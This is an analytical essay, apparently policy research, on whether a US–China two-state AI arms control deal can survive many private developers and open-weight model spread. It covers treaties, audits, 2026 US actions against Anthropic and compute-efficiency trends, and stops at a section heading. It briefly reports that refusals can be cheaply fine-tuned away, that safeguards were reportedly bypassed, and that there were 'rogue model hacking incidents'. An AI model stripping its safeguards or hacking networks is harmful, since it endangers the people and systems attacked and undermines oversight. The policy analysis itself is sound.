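# The many-actors objection to Kissinger and Allison's US–China AI arms control model

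## What Kissinger and Allison proposed, and the objection to it

Arms control means that rivals limit their weapons, or the use of them, through formal treaties or tacit restraint. The best-known cases date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear arsenals and worked together to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state who had taken part in that diplomacy, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They called on the United States and China to begin something similar for artificial intelligence. Under their two-state model, Washington and Beijing would first agree on limits on dangerous AI between themselves, then widen the arrangement to other countries.

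The many-actors objection is that two governments cannot control AI this way, because private companies build the most capable systems and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. The strength of the objection depends on how the nuclear bargain worked and which parts of it required that only two parties have the capability.

### How a nuclear duopoly produced restraint

Allison (2024) later recommended the article as "a good starting point" for the history, which begins with a failed attempt to put atomic weapons under international control. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and it had not decided what to do with it. Henry Stimson, President Truman's secretary of war, proposed sharing it with Moscow and London in a great-power "condominium" that would prevent further spread. A committee under Dean Acheson went further and proposed that a new United Nations authority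 own all atomic weapons and that no country be allowed to build its own. The Soviet representative at the UN, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan in 1946, and three years later the Soviet Union had a bomb.

Kissinger and Allison apply a rule from this episode to AI. They argue that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival, so schemes that require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty fail. They therefore dismiss Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body.

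In Kissinger and Allison's account, the nuclear controls that worked grew out of self-interest. Each superpower wanted to keep the bomb from third countries, since any new nuclear state might threaten it. Each also feared that terrorists or rogue groups on its own territory might get hold of a weapon, and built security systems to prevent it. But a rogue group with a stolen Soviet weapon could threaten Americans, and one with a stolen American weapon could threaten the Soviets, so each government had a stake in how well the other guarded its arsenal. The two governments therefore discussed the danger and told each other what they were doing about it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that the Americans shared the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon inert without the right code.

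Mutual vulnerability pushed the two governments further toward restraint. By 1962, US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. At their peak, the two arsenals together held more than 60,000 weapons. Both governments looked for a way out of mutual assured destruction and found none, so they learned to limit themselves and to persuade the other side to do the same.

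Before that point, the two states had tacitly agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance and had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither side would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Later treaties limited missile launchers, eliminated intermediate-range nuclear forces and reduced the number of remaining weapons. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. Kissinger and Allison give most weight to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, through which 186 countries have pledged not to develop nuclear arsenals; nine states had them in 2023.

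### The premise and the plan

Kissinger and Allison apply this history to AI on the factual premise that no country except the United States and China has the skilled people, the laboratories and the computing power to train the most sophisticated models. They infer that the two countries have only a short time to set guidelines against the most dangerous advances and applications. Klyman and Piliero, who criticize the nuclear analogy, accept much of this. They say the two countries lack the absolute monopoly that Washington and Moscow once had, but control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI.

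Kissinger and Allison's plan starts with domestic measures. They credit the leading American companies with a sense of responsibility to the country as well as to shareholders, citing the companies' own guidelines for assessing risk before deployment and the joint pledge that seven of them made at the White House in July 2023. They say every company able to train new models should set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work. They also want the president and Congress to appoint a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies to propose mandatory safeguards. The two safeguards they specify are continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train a model such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, and a stress test for extreme risks before a company releases a new model.

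Internationally, Kissinger and Allison proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talk privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic applications, and how it was ensuring that its companies did not export risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others would inform the next round of talks. It would be modelled on Track II diplomacy, in which people respected for their judgment meet without formally representing their governments. A global order would come only in the longer run. Scientists and members of the national commissions would do the preparatory work, and countries with advanced AI programmes would then formally negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects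 civilian nuclear sites.

The early stages of the plan involve little arms control. Two presidents comparing notes, with scientists advising them, would not cap any capability or provide verification, a way for each side to check whether the other keeps its word. Such steps are closer to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary moves, like a hotline or an advance notification, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The plan has binding rules at its two ends, in the American commission's safeguards and in the eventual international agency. In between, control depends entirely on each government policing its own companies.

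### The differences that Kissinger and Allison named

Kissinger and Allison did consider the role of companies. They wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were "at least as significant as the similarities". One of the three differences they named is that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private entrepreneurs and companies drive AI. In 2023 scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a handful of startups were far ahead of governments, and Kissinger and Allison thought it "certain" that firms locked in competition with one another would give national interests too little weight.

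AI is also digital, so its deployment is difficult to observe. Warheads are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Cold War restraint emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. Finally, nuclear arms control developed over decades, while AI was advancing and spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations. Restraints had to be in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 thought likely within five years.

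A critic who points out that private firms build AI is therefore repeating what Kissinger and Allison already say. The objection has to be that their remedies are inadequate for the difficulties they list. To restrain the companies, they propose guidelines the companies write themselves and a commission that can recommend rules but not enact them. For the counting problem, they suggest that Americans track computing capacity, but they offer no way for Beijing to check the result or for Washington to check China's capacity. For the problem of speed, they propose an early meeting, followed by a national discussion and then an international one. In the nuclear case, the Nonproliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. They propose nothing for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, and the Chinese systems they describe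 are all proprietary.

### Two claims, which can fail separately

The claim about companies is that a government may not be in a position to make promises on their behalf. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, gives a standard definition of arms control, in which states agree to limit how they research, develop, build, field or use weapons. A state that signs such an agreement answers for its own conduct. That was enough for nuclear weapons because, as McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, governments themselves are responsible for developing and maintaining them and for their safety. An American president who promised Xi that no American system would cross some line would be answering for firms that the government does not own. The president would also have a reason to go easy on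 those firms, since strict rules might end the United States' lead, a dilemma that McNamara describes. So the bargain also requires each government to hold its companies to the agreement, which governments may be unable to do. If Beijing suspects that Washington can't, it will discount the American promise from the start.

The claim about spread would still stand even if both governments had complete command of their companies. A deal between two parties controls a technology only while the two can keep it from everyone else, which was comparatively easy with nuclear weapons. As Klyman and Piliero point out, others tend to notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists move across borders. But once a developer has released an AI model openly, very little can prevent its proliferation. Built-in guardrails don't help much either, because users can cheaply remove them by fine-tuning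 the model, which means training it further on data they choose.

The premise that there are only two AI superpowers answers the many-actors objection less well than it appears to, because it concerns who can train the most advanced models. Training them takes scarce chips and people with rare skills. Running or altering a finished model takes far less, so other actors may have the technology even if only two countries can make it.

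Spread to a few more states is not enough to support the objection, because nuclear weapons spread too. Seven states beyond the original two now have them, including Britain and France, which built their own arsenals although they had American protection. Kissinger and Allison still count the nuclear regime as a success, with good reason, and by the same measure a few extra AI powers would not defeat the two-state model. Spread to small groups might defeat it. Kissinger and Allison ask at the start of their article whether AI will enable individuals or small groups to produce viruses that kill on a scale once reserved for great powers, and a treaty between two governments has little hold over such groups.

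### Who is answering whom

Few critics have answered the article by name. The nearest thing to a direct rebuttal appeared a month later in The Strategist. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) argued that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help build a nonproliferation regime while enforcing another one against China, through the restrictions it imposed in October 2022 on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This objection does not concern the number of actors.

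In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz restate the three differences and conclude that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because countries are still working out what they want from AI in national security. They favour confidence-building measures in the meantime. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an argument against racing towards superintelligence, cites Kissinger and Allison's article in a footnote.

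The historian Niall Ferguson supports Kissinger's position and adds two proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also wants the United States and China to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software. Both proposals address the least developed parts of the 2023 plan. He is more hopeful about Beijing's motives than The Strategist's commentators, because he argues that China needs an agreement now since it is behind.

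The writers who press the many-actors points hardest are mostly responding to people other than Kissinger and Allison. Klyman and Piliero make both points, and note that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two, but they are writing about the nuclear analogy in general, and their examples include the UN secretary-general's idea of an IAEA for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) starts from an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. McNamara sets out the case for and against arms control parallels without citing Kissinger and Allison. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, does not mention them either in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that there are only two AI superpowers, but he lists the many competing private developers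 and the threat from non-state groups among the ways in which AI differs from earlier arms control.

Sullivan, like Klyman and Piliero, still wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate. Klyman and Piliero even think that the two countries' share of computing power allows them to decide what controls to place on advanced AI. But all three writers reject the idea that a nuclear-style deal between two states would be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects AI arms control outright, though it does not name Kissinger and Allison's article. Its case rests mainly on the expectation that China would cheat and that nobody could verify its compliance.

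### Whether the analogy's defence is also a defence of the plan

Supporters of the two-state model might look for help in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. She collects five standard criticisms of the analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, non-state actors play a large part in its research and development, people disagree about its risks, and its development is fast and uncertain. Kissinger and Allison had already conceded three of these.

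Hatz replies that the critics misunderstand the analogy's purpose. She argues that people can use nuclear history to find concepts for thinking about strategic competition, avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and Hatz thinks it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

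Hatz defends the comparison well, but she separates these uses from "direct policy transfer", which does require close similarity. Kissinger and Allison use the analogy in both ways. They cite the failed plan of 1946 as a warning against a global AI authority, and Hatz's argument covers that use. But they also propose that two powers talk first, bring in other countries later and finally create a counterpart to the IAEA. This transfers a policy, with adaptations, so the two cases need to be alike in the relevant ways. A reader could therefore accept Hatz's whole defence and still conclude that the two-state model will fail.

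Some of the works she reviews suggest the same. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had reached mutual vulnerability, and that a similar basis for agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. If they are right, a common fear of AI's spread may not be a sufficient basis for agreement, and Kissinger and Allison would have the two countries start too early. Most of the studies that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, citing the prominence of non-state actors among other reasons. Even Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through the supply of chips much as governments control fissile material, acknowledge that releasing a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

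## Whether governments can commit the companies that build AI

An American or Chinese leader would have to answer for fewer companies than Klyman and Piliero's count suggests. Their figures for 2023, 51 models from firms and two from governments, cover notable models of every kind, whereas a deal on the most dangerous systems would concern far fewer developers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in front and names five others that work on frontier models: Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Ferguson estimates that about five companies, and at most a dozen, are in the race. Since all of these developers are companies, the two governments would still face the problem of committing them to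 a deal.

### Giving the companies a seat

One response is to have the companies sign too. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, argued for this in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), two months before Kissinger and Allison's article appeared. They wrote that governments "neither understand nor control AI", and they expected a handful of businesses to determine its course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Washington or Brussels did. They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign any agreement on AI, though without the full rights of states. Suleyman's own company might have been among those invited, which is a reason for some caution about the argument.

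Bremmer and Suleyman thought the nuclear comparison was out of date, but they still favoured diplomacy between states, provided that companies took part in the wider system. One of the three international regimes they proposed would prevent an all-out arms race between governments, and they called China and the United States the two players that matter most. They doubted that the two would cooperate easily, since each feared the other's lead more than it feared the technology.

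It is less clear what a company's signature would add. A company that joins the negotiations can supply technical knowledge and can't later complain that nobody consulted it. But if it signed the agreement and then broke it, only a state could fine it, close its data centres or prosecute its managers.

Arms control specialists have also begun to treat AI companies as participants in arms control. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, call them "powerful actors" whose decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. They say that states have lost some of their primacy over disruptive dual-use technologies and are unlikely to regain it. In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar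 in California, where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven principles, one of which obliges AI developers to help govern risks before they materialise. Several leading companies and some states have endorsed continuing the process.

The Asilomar forum can't compel anyone, and Shaw and colleagues complain that many firms still don't regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Some firms do this work voluntarily. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and takes it as a sign that the industry stands outside the existing treaties.

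### Allison's two positions

Allison himself writes in *The National Insecurity of AI*, his notes from a 2024 Aspen Strategy Group workshop, that private companies "make the key choices" about which models to train, which risks to accept and what to disclose. He dismisses proposals to nationalise the leading laboratories as "sheer fantasy", because Americans have little confidence in their government and politicians depend on money from wealthy individuals and companies. Unless there is a major catastrophe, he expects Washington to have no more success in limiting AI over the coming decade than it had with social media.

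In the same essay, he recommends exploring AI arms control with China. He argues that each Cold War superpower would have liked a nuclear monopoly but preferred a duopoly to a world with several nuclear powers, and so had a reason to cooperate with the other.

These positions are consistent if the two governments only explore, or if they bargain over things they control themselves. In his Cold War examples, Washington and Moscow could agree about launch controls and warhead numbers because they owned the weapons. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree on how their armed forces use AI, or on what they will tell each other about accidents, without first gaining control of any company. They could also draft terms to have ready after a catastrophe, the exception Allison allows.

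But the two-state model eventually requires limits on what companies train and release, so Washington would be promising Beijing something that Allison expects it to be unable to deliver for ten years. He doesn't address this conflict, which is a more serious problem for the model than anything in his 2023 article with Kissinger. That article conceded only that companies lead the field.

### How much the number of companies matters

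Suppose that *n* developers act independently and each has the same probability *p* of breaking an agreed rule in a given year, with better supervision lowering *p*. All of them comply with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one breach is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

| Number of developers | Chance of a breach if *p* = 5% | Chance of a breach if *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
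| 12 | 46% | 6% |
| 24 | 71% | 11% |

If each developer has a 5% chance of a breach, moving from two developers to 24 raises the chance of at least one breach from about 10% to about 70%. This is the many-actors objection in its simplest form. But if supervision cuts each developer's probability to 0.5%, the chance for 24 developers falls to about 11%, close to that for two developers at 5%. When *p* is small, the risk is roughly *n* times *p*, so a government can make up for having twelve times as many developers by cutting each one's probability of a breach to about a twelfth.

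The percentages are made up, and nobody knows whether supervision could cut breaches tenfold. Real developers also don't act independently: a firm that sees a rival cheat has more reason to cheat, so one breach may lead to others. An 11% chance is still dangerous if a single breach could cause a catastrophe, and more firms mean more work for inspectors. Still, with a dozen or fewer companies at the frontier, the disagreement is mainly about domestic enforcement, and the number of firms matters less.

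### How treaties have reached private firms

Governments have made promises on behalf of private companies before. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state bears international responsibility for what its companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise their activities. A government that must answer for a private satellite has good reason to require a licence for its launch. Klyman and Piliero suggest that if other countries similarly held a state responsible for a catastrophic AI system built on its territory, its government would have an incentive to police its developers.

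The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further, because it brings international inspectors into private plants. Each member state must pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities report to their government, which declares the plants to the inspectorate. Inspectors visit some of the declared plants to check the declarations. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at short notice. Companies are bound by national law rather than by the convention, and their government answers to the other members if that law fails. China is a party to both this convention and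 the Outer Space Treaty.

So states can make commitments for private industry. But chemical inspectors have lists of substances and quantities to check, and AI inspectors would have nothing so definite. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". The Chemical Weapons Convention was also a fairly small burden for most chemical companies, since nerve agents were not their business. A limit on frontier models would apply to AI companies' main product, so they would have much more reason to resist or evade it.

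Auditors might provide some of the information that a physical inventory cannot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. There are so few of these companies that a government could afford to put auditors in every one, with access to training records, test results and unreleased models. The American effort is now small. Ferguson says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, has a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory pays a senior researcher.

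The lawyers Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) make auditing part of a US–China arrangement. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. This directly answers the claim about companies, because auditors would check the firms' conduct and neither government would have to rely on the other's assurances.

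Their argument from rationality concerns states, though, and companies have different interests. Restraint might be best for both countries even if it caused a particular laboratory to lose its lead, its investors or its best staff. Each government would have to impose penalties large enough to make compliance worthwhile for the company too. Audits would help, since a penalty deters little if nobody detects the offence.

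### Would a deal calm the companies, or bind only the American ones?

Ferguson describes two linked races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He argues that détente between the superpowers would reduce the companies' need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior". Many critics would instead have Washington bring its companies under control before it bargains with Beijing.

His own evidence suggests how this might work. Opponents of regulation in the United States constantly invoke China. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that AI rules would let China take the lead. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing new models because he thought it would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. If Beijing accepted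 comparable limits, this argument would lose much of its force.

Détente between the United States and China would not end the companies' competition for customers, capital and researchers. Ferguson compares the leading firms to the five families of *The Godfather*, and thinks a regulator would have as little control over them as the FBI had over organised crime in the mid-twentieth century. He also wants a binding agreement among the companies, but it is unclear who would enforce it if regulators are that weak. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval. An agreement among American firms alone would not be enough either. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among several well-resourced laboratories in more than one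 country.

Dodge and Hochberg expect any agreement to restrain American firms alone. They argue that American companies would obey the rules "more or less" because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up.

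Dodge and Hochberg think that Washington would bind its companies all too effectively, while Beijing could bind its own but would choose not to. This is a serious objection to AI arms control, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments cannot control companies. Bremmer and Suleyman also say that China has integrated its technology companies into the state. If this is right, Beijing's promises are doubtful because it may not intend to keep them, and independent inspection matters more than any new power over Chinese firms.

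Their confidence that American companies would obey their government also looks exaggerated, partly on their own evidence. They cite reports that Chinese customers kept access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud after OpenAI had nominally banned the region, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Klyman and Piliero add that Nvidia repeatedly circumvented American export controls on chips. Washington had written those controls itself and had every reason to enforce them against a rival. Companies might well look for gaps in an arms control treaty too.

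### What governments could see and compel in 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could quickly stop a frontier company from offering its models. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and they stayed offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Two weeks into the shutdown, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It then lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

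Other companies seem to have learned from the order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. This is hard to reconcile with Bremmer and Suleyman's prediction that companies would set AI's course regardless of Washington, and it weakens Allison's comparison with social media. However, the order restricted who could use models that Anthropic had already trained and did not stop the company from building better ones, so Allison's doubt about limiting the *advance* of AI has not really been tested.

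The legal basis for the June order is also weak. Commerce relied on export control law, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, and it is unsettled whether the law covers such use. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks. Lasting limits on research would face further obstacles. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), classifying dangerous AI research would have to meet the narrow conditions under which American courts allow the government to block publication in advance, and requiring prior approval would face the constraints of administrative law. A treaty commitment meant to last for decades should survive a lawsuit and a change of president, so Washington would need firmer authority for it than an emergency letter.

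The regular system of review is weaker still. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, asks companies to submit their most powerful models to the government before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the review as voluntary and says the order does not require licenses. Lawfare reports that the signed version cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and that the companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

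Washington had still not published its review framework in October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy would be a serious problem in an arms control deal, because Beijing could not check whether American companies were obeying rules it had never seen. California has a public law on frontier AI transparency, but Ziosi and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust but Verify* that the state is still deciding how to implement it. The White House has also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

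The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a government using its power to oppose limits on AI. Anthropic had sought limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that firms using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. By August the administration was in federal court over the designation, according to the Center for American Progress. The government was able to severely penalise a leading developer, but it did so because the company wanted more limits on military AI. A treaty would require Washington to use the same pressure to enforce limits, and this case offers no evidence that it wants to.

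Governments also have limited knowledge of what happens inside these companies, even though they have the power to punish them. The June shutdown began after Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Rasser notes that it is still unclear whether any third party had confirmed the finding before the government acted. The US government had no trusted process of its own for assessing the finding.

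A promise between Washington and Beijing to warn each other about AI incidents would face the same difficulty. The Center for American Progress refers to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents", and a government may depend on the developer to disclose them. If a company's system broke into a foreign network and the company kept quiet for months, its government would have nothing to report. To avoid this, the government would need to require companies to notify it promptly and have inspectors who could find out when one did not.

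## Whether two countries can keep dangerous AI from spreading

Even if Washington and Beijing could hold all their own companies to an agreement, dangerous AI might still reach people whom neither government controls. Someone could download a published model or train an equally capable one. The two governments have far more power over what their companies publish than over what outsiders train, so their ability to limit the spread depends largely on how long outsiders would need to build such a model themselves.

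### What a developer gives up by publishing a model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous answers, ban customers and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 assessment by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why the company permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, pass it on and run it unmonitored on a private machine. The company can take down the official download, but it can't delete the copies.

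A published model still refuses some harmful requests, but Klyman and Piliero noted that users can cheaply fine-tune the refusals away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites studies in which this took minutes or cost less than a dollar. One of those studies found the same weakness in closed models that customers are allowed to fine-tune, though the developer of a closed model can close the customer's account.

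Tests of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, show that its refusals are uneven to begin with. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers at CAISI report that the model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks but none of the ten tasks that had it develop a working exploit step by step. The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place, so its results are a lower bound on what a determined user could get.

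### AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium

Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Both are scarce, and the nonproliferation regime works largely by controlling who gets them. In their AI Frontiers article against the nuclear framework, Horowitz and Kahn call such an input "excludable" and describe the regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders can't get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input.

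Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn accept this but think it gives only temporary and partial control. Smugglers have moved many advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. People can also copy a training method or a finished model without using it up, which they can't do with uranium.

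Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They suggest that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses, most crime, and core military functions such as intelligence and logistics. If so, controlling the few companies at the frontier would not restrict most consequential uses of AI.

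This argument damages the two-state model, but it covers more than Kissinger and Allison were trying to prevent. They were worried about catastrophes. Their plan could still succeed if every fraudster had a capable chatbot, but not if models just behind the frontier helped small groups make a pandemic virus. In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn thought it was still uncertain whether such dangers were real or hypothetical. If they are hypothetical, the spread of AI matters less, but the case for arms control is also weaker.

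The political scientist James Fearon takes the danger more seriously. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability, and that the main threat is wider access to weapons of mass destruction. On cyberattacks, AISI has since reported that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

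### The strongest model and a fixed level of capability

The debate over the duopoly often confuses the question of who can build the world's strongest model with the question of who can build one that reaches some fixed level of danger. American and Chinese developers may stay ahead of everyone else indefinitely, but the cost of reaching that fixed level keeps falling, so more and more countries and firms can do it.

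Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it falls. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and related capability to training compute with the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of computing operations used to train it, *k* is the benefit of adding compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

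At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1/36 as many in two years, or about 2.8 × 10^24. If each Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 100-day training run would need about 800 chips instead of about 29,000.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. At twofold, the requirement after two years would be 1/4 of its starting level rather than 1/36.

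The estimate also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which they probably don't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations bring little or no benefit at low compute and more as training runs grow. An amateur with a few chips would therefore gain much less than the sixfold figure suggests, though a state or company with 800 chips might get much of the benefit.

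Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are consistent with a rapid decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 training operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with perhaps eleven times as much compute. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and if Moonshot trained its model partly on the output of stronger ones, the comparison leaves out some of the compute that Kimi K2.5 depended on.

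Figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company, support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high.

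A forum commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another replied that "most" does not rule out that the strongest Claude models used more, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

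If the leading developer trained today's model with *R* times as much compute as an outsider has, and algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, the outsider can match that model after ln *R* / ln *g* years.

| Outsider's compute, as a share of the leader's | Wait if *g* = 2 | Wait if *g* = 3 | Wait if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1/100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
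| 1/1,000 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The table assumes that the outsider never buys another chip and learns each new method as soon as the leaders do. More chips would shorten its wait for a given capability, and secrecy about methods would lengthen it. Even so, most waits are several years long, and by then the leaders will have far stronger models. Two states could therefore keep their lead and still fail to stop any particular capability from spreading.

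### How far behind the published models are

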